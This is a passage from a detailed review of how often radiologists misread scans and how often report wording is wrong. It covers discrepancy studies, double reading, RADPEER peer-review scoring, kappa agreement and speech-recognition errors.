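Published rates rise sharply when a senior radiologist routinely checks every report. In Nottingham, consultants (the British equivalent of attendings) review all CT and MRI scans that residents have reported overnight. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) compared the residents' and consultants' reports for all 993 such scans over three weeks in 2022. The consultants had made notable changes to 144 reports (14.5%). In 56 (5.6%), the change could have altered the patient's treatment, and in 18 of those (1.8% of all scans) the resident had missed or misread a critical finding. In four-fifths of the 56, the resident had not mentioned the finding, a share at the top of Brady's range for perceptual errors.

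These figures are close to those for the 7,209 on-call CT reports described earlier. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found similar figures for 1,250 CT scans that trainees reported and consultants then checked.

| Series | Examinations | How discrepancies came to light | All discrepancies | Those the study rated more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamoureux and colleagues | 1.9 million teleradiology readings, mixed | Client hospitals reported them | 0.5% | |
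| Mellnick and colleagues | 153,420 by residents, mostly without MRI | Attendings reviewed at end of shift | 1.4% | 0.007% critical |
| *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call* | 135,902 by residents, mixed | Seniors scored about a third of reports | | 1.7% major |
| Soffa and colleagues | 6,703, mixed | Quality improvement study | 3.48% | |
| RADPEER pilot | Over 20,000, mixed | Colleagues scored earlier reports | 3–3.5% | |
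| Texas hospitals | 35 radiologists, seven years | Researchers reviewed readings | 4.4% | 3% below standard of care |
| *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* | 1,250 CT by trainees | Consultants issued final reports | 14% | 6% major |
| Dean and colleagues | 993 CT and MRI by residents | Consultants reviewed every report | 14.5% | 5.6% could alter treatment, 1.8% major |
| *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* | 7,209 CT | Compared with a reference report | 16.9% | 6% clinically important |

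Three departments that compared every CT report with a final version each found clinically important changes in about 6% of reports. Their similar results are more informative than the often-quoted 3–5%, but they cover only CT and MRI, and mostly trainees. The rate also depends on the definition of "important". Nottingham's stricter category gave a rate of 1.8%, almost the same as the 1.7% for major discrepancies in the larger resident series.

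The severity of the errors counted affects the rate as much as any other choice. Galloway puts RADPEER's rate of major discrepancies at 2.1%, thirty times the 0.07% that an abstract in the American Roentgen Ray Society's *2024 ARRS Annual Meeting* takes from a 2009 RADPEER study. The lower figure counts only misinterpretations of findings that a radiologist should get right every time.

### Type of scan and type of patient

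Some of the gap between these series comes from differences in the scans and patients, not from how the reports were checked. In *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call*, the major discrepancy rate was 3.7% for MRI, 2.4% for CT, 1.4% for X-rays and 0.6% for ultrasound. At those rates, a department that read four X-rays for every CT would report 1.6%, while one that read equal numbers of CT and MRI scans would report about 3%, even if their radiologists were equally skilled. In the St Louis series, the discrepancy rate was 1.88% for inpatients and 1.35% for emergency department patients, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

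The rate also varies with the part of the body scanned. In the Nottingham study it was 21.6% for scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis but 5.4% for scans of blood vessels, probably because there is more to find in the first group. A CT of the abdomen shows a dozen organs, any of which can hold something unexpected, and a scan counted as discrepant if the resident overlooked even one notable finding.

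Case mix can make experienced readers look worse than beginners. In St Louis the discrepancy rate rose with each year of training, from 1.31% to 1.65% to 1.88%. It fell from 1.8% to 1.5% in *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call*, and Nottingham showed no clear trend. It's unlikely that training made the St Louis residents worse. Dean and colleagues suggest that senior residents may take on more of the complex scans, and may commit to a definite reading where a junior would leave the question to the consultant. Case mix can also distort a comparison between a department's rate and a published one, and the person making the comparison usually doesn't know the mix behind either number.

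### Forty million errors a year

Brady estimates that radiologists make about 40 million errors a year worldwide by applying a 4% error rate to an estimated one billion examinations a year, citing *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes*. Yee's account of Brady's conference talk gives the figure as "at least" 40 million, which turns a rough average into a minimum.

The calculation assumes that a rate from a few series, at least two of them American, holds for every kind of scan in every country. It also assumes that a radiologist reads every examination, although Brady says only that radiologists read most of them, and it counts each discrepancy as an error by the first reader. The result depends heavily on the 4% rate. The teleradiology rate of 0.5% would give 5 million errors, the St Louis rate would give 14 million, and the Nottingham rate would give 145 million, although it would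 be rash to apply that rate to ordinary X-rays.

Bruno (2017), in *256 Shades of gray*, does a similar calculation for the United States. About 500 million examinations at a 4% error rate, divided among 30,000 radiologists, comes to nearly 700 errors per radiologist per year. Bruno calls 4% a minimum, saying that no reported measurement has ever fallen below it, but the RADPEER pilot, Soffa and colleagues and the St Louis series had already reported lower rates. Bruno later co-authored the teleradiology study that found 0.5%.

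These calculations don't measure harm, because the series behind the 4% did not follow the patients. Bruno tries to estimate harm from the reports that Pennsylvania hospitals filed with a state safety authority. Radiology accounted for just under 5% of those harm reports. Applied to an estimated 12 million diagnostic errors a year in the country, that share gives about 19 errors per radiologist a year. Bruno takes the gap between 19 and 700 as support for the view that most errors go undetected or do no harm. That is plausible, but those are very different outcomes, and the calculation can't separate them. It also combines two estimates that were never meant to be used together.

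Studies that looked at what happened after a discrepancy provide better evidence. *The clinical impact of resident attending discrepancies in on call radiology reporting* traced 1,482 discrepancies. Doctors changed the patient's management in 661 cases (44.6%), or 0.62% of all the examinations. The most common change was ordering another scan, and in 50 cases the change was a procedure such as surgery. In Nottingham, Dean and colleagues checked the records of patients with discrepant reports two years later and found no documented harm, even among those whose resident had missed a critical finding.

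Neither result shows that misreadings are harmless, because in both hospitals a senior radiologist caught the error and the patients still got the right treatment. In Nottingham this happened by the next morning. The misreadings most likely to hurt someone are those that nobody catches, so they are missing from these studies.

### Whether radiologists have improved

Radiologists often say that their error rate has not changed since Garland's time. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* says that the prevalence of errors does not appear to have changed since researchers first estimated it in the 1960s. In RSNA's *Human Error In Radiology*, Bruno says that a radiologist from 1949 would not recognise the field, yet the error rate is the same. Bruno concludes that the cause must be a human factor that better technology and knowledge do not affect.

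The evidence that misreading rates have barely changed since the 1950s is weaker than it sounds. The miss rate in collections of abnormal examinations has stayed near 30%, but researchers choose those collections in ways that affect the rate, as the range from 19% to 90% for lung cancer shows. For everyday work, there is no measured rate from the 1950s to compare with later ones. Garland's 5% came from an invented example, and the Texas review dates from 1998, almost forty years later.

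Examinations have also grown. In *The practice of radiology needs to change*, Maskell recalls that an examination used to consist of a few images and took a minute or two to read, whereas one today may contain thousands of images and take half an hour or longer. A radiologist who makes an error in 4% of modern CT scans has looked at far more anatomy for each error than one who made an error in 4% of chest films. The error rate per examination could therefore stay the same even if radiologists had improved a lot.

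*In the Literature* (2007) discusses an article in which Berlin asked whether accuracy had improved over five decades. It adds that even if the proportion of errors has stayed the same, the growth in imaging has benefited more people. A CT scan can show a small tumour that a chest film would not reveal. If the radiologist overlooks it, the miss counts as an error, but in 1959 the same tumour would not have appeared in any statistics.

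## How far a second radiologist can serve as the judge

Most published misreading rates come from comparing one radiologist's report with another's. In studies of report checkers, a few senior radiologists usually decide which reports contain an error. In both cases the judges can be wrong, which can raise or lower the measured error rate.

Suppose two equally good radiologists look at the same 1,000 scans separately and decide whether each one shows a fracture. Each gets 10% wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 180 scans. A study that treats the second radiologist's answers as correct will put the first one's error rate at 18%, although half of those mistakes are the second radiologist's own. It will also miss the first radiologist's mistakes on the 10 scans that both misread. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a faint fracture is hard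 for everyone to see. If the two radiologists make most of their mistakes on the same scans, they will seldom disagree, and the measured rate can fall far below 10%.

A second reader can mislead, as a British study of CT colonography, a CT scan of the bowel, shows. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) includes the study, in which two radiologists independently read the scans of 186 patients. Single reading found 11 cancers and raised 5 false alarms, while double reading found 12 cancers and raised 10 false alarms. A study that treated the second reader's findings as correct would have counted six misses against the first reader, five of them wrongly.

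### Colleagues and subspecialists

Geijer and Geijer searched 1,610 papers and kept 46 studies of double reading by qualified radiologists, leaving out screening, mammography and the checking of residents' reports. Rates of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The reviewers could not calculate a meaningful average because the studies defined a significant discrepancy too differently.

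In some studies, the second reader was a peer with similar training. In others it was a subspecialist, a radiologist who concentrates on one part of the body, such as the brain, or one group of patients, such as children. The table shows some of the larger studies of each kind.

| Scans | Second reader | Discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neuroradiology cases | Neuroradiologist at the same institution | 2% clinically significant |
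| 11,222 CT, MRI and ultrasound scans | Group of colleagues | 2.7% needed a changed report |
| 3,779 emergency teleradiology cases | Colleague reading in parallel | 3.8% |
| 1,081 emergency head CT scans | Neuroradiologist | 0.4% clinically significant |
| 3,865 X-rays of children's limbs | Paediatric radiologist | 2.7% misses or false alarms |
| 4,534 CT and MRI scans of the nervous system | Neuroradiologist | 7.7% clinically important |
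| 506 second opinions on such scans | Neuroradiologist | 13% major |
| 773 children's cases sent to a children's hospital | Paediatric radiologist | 22% major |

The peers in the table disagreed in 2–4% of cases, and the subspecialists in 0.4% to 22%. The table's rates of 0.4% and 13% are especially hard to reconcile because both come from neuroradiologists checking general radiologists' work.

In a study by Jordan and colleagues, neuroradiologists reread 1,081 urgent head CT scans from two institutions and disagreed with the original report on 14. Four of the disagreements, or 0.4% of the scans, called for a change in the patient's management. *The role of specialist neuroradiology second opinion reporting* (Briggs and colleagues, 2008) covers a year of second opinions by three British neuroradiologists. In 13% of cases there was a major discrepancy with the original report, meaning that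 the new opinion significantly affected the patient's management, and in another 21% there was a minor one. Data were incomplete for 141 of the 506 cases, so the percentages presumably refer to the other 365.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the scans reached the second reader. Neurologists requested most of the second opinions in Briggs's hospital, and they are most likely to ask when a case is difficult or the report does not fit the patient. Emergency departments scan many heads that turn out to be normal. The type of scan explains little of the gap. Most of Briggs's cases were MRI and all of Jordan's were CT, but Briggs and colleagues found similar discrepancy rates for the two scan types.

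Studies of children show the same pattern. Doctors sending patients to the children's hospital asked for a second reading of an X-ray in only 41 of the 773 cases, and in 37% of those the paediatric radiologist strongly disagreed with the original report. In another study, a paediatric radiologist reread thousands of ordinary limb X-rays, and the rate was 2.7%. The two studies covered different body parts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

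A subspecialist usually proves right when the diagnosis is later established. The second opinion was more accurate in 84% of the cases that could be checked in the study of 4,534 neurological scans, and in 90% at the children's hospital. Pearson's *Oncologic neurorads giving second-opinion reads hit 100 percent correct rate* describes a study of 283 brain, head and neck scans from cancer patients. Reports differed in 55 cases, and in 42 of these the difference would have changed the patient's treatment or the stage of the disease. Follow-up was available for 35 of those 42, and the second opinion was right in all 35.

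If the children's hospital was right in 90% of all its major disagreements, its 22% rate would fall only to about 20%. A subspecialist is therefore a good judge of difficult scans that another doctor has sent for a second opinion. The resulting rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, though. None of these checks covers scans on which both radiologists made the same mistake.

The same work can also yield different error rates when different radiologists check it. In a study of 1,303 body CT scans taken after hours and read by radiologists without abdominal training, core members of the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the scans they checked. Radiologists for whom the division was a secondary role found them in 2.0%. Unless the core members received harder scans, more than half of the difference between a good department and a poor one could come from who does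 the checking.

Geijer and Geijer warn that the error rates a subspecialist finds on second reading may be inflated, because the same person decides what should have been in the report. They still conclude that, because of the time double reading takes, it might be more efficient to have subspecialists do the first reading.

### Disagreement and changes in care

Most disagreements do not affect the patient. At Yale's trauma centre, an attending radiologist in the emergency department read each CT scan immediately, and a subspecialist checked it within 24 hours. The subspecialist sent back a copy of the report with handwritten comments, and the original radiologist decided whether to change the report. *Evaluation of an Emergency Radiology Quality Assurance Program* (Yoon, 2002) followed up 512 abdominal and pelvic scans of injured patients from this system.

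The two radiologists disagreed on 153 of the 512 scans (29.9%). The original radiologist left the report unchanged in 95 of those cases. Doctors changed the care of 12 patients, which is 7.8% of the 153 cases and 2.3% of all 512. The abstract of the journal version, *Evaluation of an emergency radiology quality assurance program* (2002), gives only the 7.8%, right after a percentage of all cases, so a hasty reader could mistake it for a share of all the patients.

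Some of the changes were useful but modest. Two patients with torn livers stayed in bed under observation and went home later than planned. A man whose scan the first radiologist had called normal turned out to have hepatitis. A 92-year-old man received a painkiller for a broken rib. But the subspecialist also reported a ruptured bladder in one of the 12, an 80-year-old woman. She saw a urologist and received a catheter, and another scan then showed a normal bladder. She counts among the patients whose treatment the check changed, although the change resulted from the second reader's error. Six patients in all had further scans that could show which reader was right, and these supported the second reader in four cases and the first in two.

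Patients with serious injuries have so many abnormalities that the error rate depends heavily on whether a study counts injuries or patients. One French study in Geijer and Geijer's review counted injuries and found that the first reading had missed 280 of 765 (37%), but only 31 of the missed injuries, or 4% of all injuries, were major. Another French team counted patients. A second reader found missed injuries in 85 of 177 patients (48%), most of them minor, but also missed injuries in 14 patients.

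Even disagreements that radiologists rate as major often leave treatment unchanged. When a cancer centre reread the body CT scans of 143 patients who had come from other hospitals, its radiologists strongly disagreed with the outside report in 17% of cases, and treatment changed in 3%.

Radiology Business' *Emergency overreads change care for 92% of patients with discrepant outside reports* describes a very different result at UW Medicine, the University of Washington's hospital system. Radiologists there reread the CT and MRI scans of every patient transferred for emergency care. The 92% may be so far from Yale's 7.8% because the two teams started from very different sets of discrepancies. At Yale almost any handwritten correction counted. The radiologists there differed over 241 findings, and 127 of those were incidental and had no clinical importance. A hospital that recorded only the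 differences serious enough to phone the emergency doctor about would find that most of them changed care. Transferred patients are also likely to be sicker.

### Reading without the first report

The subspecialists at Yale could see the first report. Seeing it may incline a second reader to accept it, so some studies hide it.

In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015) compared neuroradiologists' reports during normal work at a Montreal hospital. After one neuroradiologist had reported a scan, the researchers returned it to the work list, and a second read it the next day as a new case. The eight neuroradiologists knew a study was under way, but fewer than 1% of their patients were in it and they could not tell which. The researchers expected the two reports to differ in about 5% of cases.

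In 18 of 119 pairs of reports (15.1%), one report mentioned a clinically relevant finding that the other left out, or the two contradicted each other. For example, one radiologist saw a brain tumour growing back after surgery and the other did not, or one thought a tumour had grown and the other called it stable. In another 11 pairs, both reports described the same finding but differed on its location or severity. Most of the differences had little effect on the patient's care.

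Guérin and colleagues also calculated a *kappa* of 0.86, which by the usual scale is almost perfect agreement. Kappa is the standard measure of agreement between readers, and it corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 reports and each flags 10 as wrong. If they picked their 10 at random, they would both flag about 1 report and both pass about 81, so they would agree on about 82. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, so 88% agreement here is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

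The Montreal kappa of 0.86 is a narrower measure than the 15.1% because it compares only whether each radiologist reported any clinically relevant finding. Two radiologists who both describe a tumour count as agreeing, even if one reports that it has grown and the other that it hasn't. A study can therefore report excellent agreement by this measure even when the radiologists disagree about something that matters to the patient's doctor.

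Second readers found far fewer major discrepancies when they knew the first report, according to a pooled analysis of CT studies by Wu and colleagues, which Guérin and colleagues cite. They found major discrepancies in 2.0% of scans when they knew the report and 12.1% when they did not. The higher figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4.4% to 29.4%, but even its lower bound is above the upper bound of 2.7% for readers who knew the report.

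Guérin and colleagues suggest two reasons why blind readings turn up more discrepancies. A reader who knows what a colleague found may stop looking once they have confirmed it, and a reviewer who knows that the reading is part of an audit may be charitable and record only the worst discrepancies. Neither condition gives an accurate error rate. Some of the extra discrepancies in a blind reading are matters of judgement, such as whether an uncertain shadow or an old sinus infection deserves a mention. In 29% of the Montreal pairs, one report mentioned an incidental finding that the other left out. Two radiologists could settle many such differences in a short conversation.

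In a study published in 2010, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital also compared radiologists' readings with their own earlier reports. Three experienced specialists in abdominal imaging reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the earlier reports. They had reported 30 of these themselves, and colleagues had reported the rest. Their new readings differed in a major way from their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%. The differences included missed findings and different judgments about whether something had grown since an earlier scan.

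Radiologists disagreed with their own earlier reports in 32% of scans. This was six points higher than their rate of disagreement with colleagues, but with so few scans the gap could easily be chance. The 32% matters because no difference in skill or training can explain it. If a colleague had written those earlier reports, an error study would have counted the same differences as the colleague's errors.

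### How RADPEER turns an opinion into a score

Most American radiologists who act as judges do so through RADPEER, which by 2016 had over 18,000 participants in more than 1,100 groups, according to *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates* (2017). A review goes through these steps:

1. A radiologist opens a patient's new scan and, for comparison, an earlier scan of the same area with its report.
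2. While comparing the two, the radiologist forms an opinion about whether the earlier report was right.
3. The radiologist gives the earlier report a score. On the scale that most of the published research uses, 1 means agreement. A score of 2 means that the earlier reader got wrong a diagnosis that radiologists would not usually make. A score of 3 means that radiologists should usually make it, and 4 that they should almost always make it.
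4. The radiologist can also mark whether the error was clinically significant.
5. The practice sends the scores to the American College of Radiology (ACR), which compiles statistics for each radiologist and facility. Practices commonly look again at any report with a 3 or a 4.

The College has since revised the scale, and some practices use a score of 0 as praise for an especially good reading.

The score measures how easy the diagnosis was, not how much the error affected the patient, so a radiologist can get a 4 for leaving out something obvious but harmless. In practice reviewers seem to score too leniently, even though they can see the newer scan, where a small tumour may have grown large, and this hindsight could make them too harsh.

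Different reviewers give the same case different scores. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) describes a test in which 21 subspecialist attendings scored the same 25 cases from a hospital's own file of discrepancies. The reviewers saw the images and a description of each discrepancy, but not the original report or its author's name. Their kappa was 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.20 when the researchers compared only whether each score was 3 or higher, the threshold for further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the reviewers disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all.

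That test is harsh in some respects. One dissenter among 21 was enough for a case to count among the 20, and all the cases came from a file of disputed readings. In a normal sample, most reports would be plainly right and reviewers would agree on them. But that agreement is of little use to a department, which uses the scores to judge disputed reports, and on those the score depended heavily on who was reviewing.

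*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013) describes how a group of outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, tried to fix some of RADPEER's practical faults. In ordinary RADPEER, radiologists can skip reviews when they are busy, and they probably skip the complex cases. In Edmonton, software picked cases at random and prompted the reviewer at the workstation. Ten reviewers received 2,241 cases and scored 1,705 (76%). One reviewer completed all the assigned cases and another only 26%, so reviewers could still skip cases despite the random selection.

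The reviewers agreed with 1,690 of the reports and found significant discrepancies, a score of 3 or 4, in ten (0.6%). The clinics did not do CT or MRI, which partly explains the low rate. Only two reports received a 2, the mildest criticism, while nine received a 3. Other RADPEER studies found 2s in 1.4–3.6% of reports, and at that rate Edmonton would have had between 24 and 61. The reviewers most likely gave a 1 to reports with which they mildly disagreed. In an earlier study, some of the comments that reviewers attached to their 1s contained criticism that deserved a 2. Within a single institution, individual reviewers have given 2s to between 0% and 7.3% of reports.

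The ten significant discrepancies in Edmonton were often not alarming. They included a calcified plaque on the lining of the lung, an old spinal fracture, and an unusually shaped kidney that a radiologist had not mentioned in reporting a bone scan. The practice's quality committee agreed that all ten were errors. Of the 57 radiologists whose work was reviewed, 88% thought the process worthwhile.

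### Outside reviewers

External reviewers have less reason than colleagues to be lenient. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, Merritt and Baram-Clothier describe a panel of experienced academic radiologists who reviewed 200 to 300 randomly chosen cases from each of 42 radiologists in five American practices, more than 12,600 cases in all. The panel found significant errors in 3.5% of cases, with rates for individual radiologists ranging from under 1% to over 7%. It found overcalls, meaning reports of disease that was not there, in a further 1–2%. Merritt and Baram-Clothier state that the rates are up to ten times those from RADPEER and conclude that external review is more objective.

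The American Medical Foundation for Peer Review and Education carried out these reviews and sells them to hospitals. It also chose a comparison that favours it. The external panel's rate was ten times a RADPEER rate of about 0.35%, but published RADPEER studies report rates of 3s and 4s from 0.2% to 3.0%, and the panel's rate is only slightly above the top of that range. The panel may also have been stricter than a working radiologist would be, since academics were judging community practices. It is still plausible that external reviewers find more errors than internal ones, because internal reviewers have to go on working with the people they criticise.

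A comparison within one department gives better evidence that routine scoring misses serious errors. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports on ten abdominal radiologists whose department ran two review systems for a year each. In one, a random review modelled on RADPEER, colleagues scored nearly 1,700 cases and found 44 discrepancies, all minor. In the other, radiologists submitted errors they had come across in any way, and the department collected 190 cases, of which 94 were significant and 36 major.

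When a sample of 1,700 contains no serious errors, the true rate is very probably below 3 in 1,700, or 0.18%. The studies of on-call CT found clinically important changes in about 6% of reports. Trainees wrote most of those reports, but even so, a rate below 0.18% would be very surprising for abdominal imaging. The reviewers either missed the serious errors, did not record them, or avoided the scans most likely to contain them. According to the researchers, radiologists often skip CT and MRI in such programmes because those reviews take longer.

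### From scoring to peer learning

Many departments have responded by replacing scores with peer learning, in which radiologists submit cases that taught them something and the department discusses them at a conference to find out why the error happened. In *Peerless Review*, published in the magazine *Radiology Today*, Orenstein described this as a welcome replacement for scoring. The ACR wrote in 2026 that peer learning had helped many practices move towards collaborative, case-based review.

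RADPEER QI, which the American College of Radiology announced for launch in the summer of 2026, combines the two approaches. Radiologists can still submit reviews of colleagues' readings as before, and practices can also record what their members have learned and appoint someone to lead case conferences.

Peer learning is probably better for radiologists but worse for measuring error rates. The 190 cases in the abdominal department came from an unknown number of scans, and radiologists chose which ones to submit, so the cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate. They could still be a useful source of real errors for studying software, but they cannot show how often a checker would encounter such errors in daily work.

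### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

A statistician can allow for reviewers' mistakes if their error rate is known, but that rate is hard to find without a reference standard. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (2023) describes a way to estimate it from the reviewers' disagreements with one another.

Several radiologists grade the same scans, for instance from 0 (no abnormality) to 2 (severe). The method uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how common each true grade is, and how often the original radiologists and the reviewers give each grade when the true grade is 0, 1 or 2. It then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each true grade for any pair of readings.

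In one worked example, the original radiologist gives a scan grade 0 and the reviewer gives it grade 1. An ordinary programme would count this as the original radiologist's error. The method instead multiplies three probabilities for each possible true grade.

| True grade | Share of all scans | Original radiologist gives 0 | Reviewer gives 1 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 41% |
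| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.042 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 5% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three. The reviewer is probably right, but there is a 41% chance that the original radiologist was right and the reviewer made the error, so the method records 0.41 of a correct reading and 0.59 of an error. The reviewers in this example are slightly more accurate than the radiologists they review, but they are still wrong this often in such cases because healthy scans are common, and even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

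The evidence for the method comes from simulated scans. Its designers describe the error rates they used as roughly informed by real programmes but effectively arbitrary. The method also needs several radiologists to read the same scans, at least until it has estimated their error rates, and departments already struggle to get one review done.

A deeper problem is that multiplying the probabilities assumes the two radiologists' errors are independent for scans of a given true grade. That assumption fails if the reviewer has seen the original report or if some lesions are hard for everyone to see. In the worked example, when both radiologists give grade 0, the chance that they are right is 97%. If they tend to miss the same lesions, the chance is lower, but their agreement doesn't show by how much.

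## How often the wording of a report is wrong

Published rates of wording errors range from about 1% to 68% of reports. Researchers counted different kinds of mistake, and some examined reports that a senior radiologist had not yet corrected. Wording errors should still be easier to count than misreadings, because a proofreader needs only the text and seldom has to settle a difference of medical opinion.

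### How mistakes get into the text

Speech recognition software chooses words based on the sound of the dictation and the surrounding words. Its errors are usually real words in the wrong place or missing words, so a spelling checker doesn't catch them. RSNA's *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports* lists background noise, accents and unfamiliar vocabulary among the problems of early software. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, lists short common words, numbers and abbreviations as common sources of error, along with the confusion of left and right in radiology. These two words sound so different that in many of those cases the radiologist probably said the wrong one. Leaving out a "no" is worse than most omissions because it reverses the meaning.

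Nuance, which then made the dictation software PowerScribe, claimed an accuracy of up to 99% in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors* (2009). Suppose the software gets each word right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. In the public American reports that Kim and colleagues used for their multipass study, X-ray reports averaged 154 words and CT reports 375. The chance that a report of average length has no wrong words is then 0.99^154, or 21%, for an X-ray and 0.99^375, or 2%, for a CT. Nearly every dictated CT report would need correcting, so a count of mistakes in signed reports largely measures how well radiologists proofread their dictation.

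Templates save dictation but introduce their own mistakes. A radiologist who starts from a ready-made normal report has to delete whatever does not apply. Patra, Premkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Radiology Reporting Errors*, give examples from an Indian hospital where this was not done, such as a normal gallbladder reported in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed, or a prostate in a woman. Radiologists there also copied details from a patient's previous report that did not apply to the new scan. On balance, templates seem to help. In the Basel data, residents made 0.2 errors per report in the findings section when they used a structured format and 2.0 when they wrote prose, but the format did not reduce confusions of left with right or one with none.

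Many people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word in Latin letters, a system called Pinyin, and then choosing among the characters that share it, so they can pick the wrong word. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a study from a hospital in Guangzhou, includes a report whose findings describe a broken left big toe and whose impression describes a broken left thumb. The Chinese words for "big toe" and "thumb" are both *muzhi* in Pinyin. Pan and colleagues give another example, "left lung business" for "left lung upper lobe", where "business" and "upper lobe" are both typed as *shangye*.

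Left-right errors and unit errors can happen with any of these methods. Another Guangzhou report gives the largest of several liver lesions as 1.2 cm in the findings and 1.2 mm in the impression. Here a proofreader can guess that 1.2 mm is wrong, since a radiologist is unlikely to measure a liver lesion that small.

### Counts from 2002 to 2014

Most of the older counts date from the years when hospitals were replacing typists with speech recognition. The highest comes from the University of Maryland, where Zombor Zoltani and colleagues examined almost 18,000 reports, a random 5% of those from three years. Zoltani presented the results at a radiology conference, apparently in 2009. According to AuntMinnie's *Factors affecting error rate in speech recognition dictation*, only 31.6% of the reports were free of errors, including punctuation and formatting errors, and 2,709 (15%) contained mistakes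 that could change or confuse the meaning.

Health Imaging's *RSNA* breaks the serious mistakes down into misspellings (5.8%), substituted words (4.8%), unintelligible phrases (1.9%) and missing words (0.8%). It presents these as shares of the 2,709 reports, but they add up to only 13.3%, so they are more likely shares of all the reports. In that case, about 140 reports were missing an important word.

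At the University of Michigan, Leslie Quint and colleagues examined 256 CT reports that doctors had discussed at weekly conferences on chest cancers. They counted an error as significant if it could convey incorrect or confusing information, and found 96 such errors in 59 reports (23%, though AuntMinnie gives 22%). The most common types were wrong words (31), nonsense phrases (19) and missing words (16). The reports were long and the patients complicated, which probably raised the rate. Quint also had the scans, and so could notice a wrong image number that someone reading only the text would miss.

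Most of the Michigan radiologists underestimated this error rate. Quint's team asked all 106 faculty radiologists to estimate the share of the department's reports that contained confusing transcription errors, and 88 replied. Of these, 55 estimated 10% or less, and only eight chose 20% to 30%. One radiologist then checked 100 of their own reports, chosen at random, and found significant errors in 25.

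In Toronto, Sarah Basma and colleagues compared 308 breast imaging reports dictated with speech recognition and 307 transcribed by typists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* (2011), 23% of the speech recognition reports and 4% of the typists' reports had at least one major error. Major errors were meant to be those that affected how the report was understood, and so the patient's care. But the 85 major errors in the speech recognition reports included 11 of punctuation, four of verb tense and three wrong plurals, few of which are likely to have affected anyone's care. Only two involved a missing or added "no", and two confused millimetres with centimetres. Basma's team suggested that radiologists might catch more mistakes by rereading a report six to 24 hours after dictating it, though few departments could wait that long.

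Other comparisons of speech recognition with typists, including the South African one described earlier, mostly agree with Toronto's. AuntMinnie's *Study speech recognition boosts error rates in radiology reports* describes a British teaching hospital where, in a week of reports from 2002, substantive errors were more than 50% more likely with speech recognition. Health Imaging's *Speech recognition demonstrates fewer errors than transcribed reports* describes a private practice in Iowa that found no significant difference, but the evidence was a conference talk by one of the practice's partners. Departments that replaced typists with speech recognition lost a second reader and gained software that misheard words, and these studies cannot separate the two effects.

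The largest of the older counts comes from the Mayo Clinic. For *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, 2015), 13 medical transcriptionists proofread a random 5% of each radiologist's signed reports every month from January 2011 to April 2014. Ignoring punctuation, they found errors in 9.7% of 213,977 reports and "material" errors in 1.9%. The other errors were mostly spelling mistakes, which Ringler and colleagues take as a sign that many radiologists preferred typing to dictating.

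The Mayo study's abstract describes a material error as one believed to alter the interpretation of the report, but its methods section counts an error as material only if the transcriptionist could not readily tell what the radiologist had meant. That rule catches unintelligible wording but can easily miss a dropped "no", because the sentence still makes sense. The 1.9% figure is therefore a better measure of how often the wording confuses readers than of how often it misleads them.

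| Hospital | Signed reports checked | Any wording error | Error that could mislead or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Almost 18,000, random sample | 68% | 15% |
| Michigan | 256 CT, mostly cancer patients | not counted | 23% |
| Toronto, speech recognition | 308 breast imaging | not given | 23% |
| Toronto, typists | 307 breast imaging | not given | 4% |
| Mayo Clinic | 213,977, random sample | 9.7% | 1.9% |

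In both Maryland and the Mayo Clinic, about a fifth of the faulty reports had a serious error, but Maryland's rates of faulty reports and serious errors were seven to eight times as high. Counting punctuation and formatting errors explains some of the gap in faulty reports but can't explain much of the gap in serious errors. The difference between the definitions "could change the meaning" and "could not tell the meaning" probably matters more there. The Mayo Clinic was also auditing every radiologist every month. Its error rate fell over the 40 months, and Ringler and colleagues think regular feedback may reduce errors.

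These figures describe speech recognition software that hospitals used more than a decade ago, so a department that wants to know its current error rate has to count again.

### Mistakes that radiologists corrected later

Errors corrected in addenda are easy to count because radiologists have already found them. Patra and colleagues reviewed every addendum to CT, MRI and ultrasound reports at their hospital in Vellore over six months of 2018. Radiologists had added at least one to 1,076 of 97,003 approved reports (1.1%). In 309 cases there was no error to correct, and the radiologist was adding information such as the result of a further scan that settled the diagnosis.

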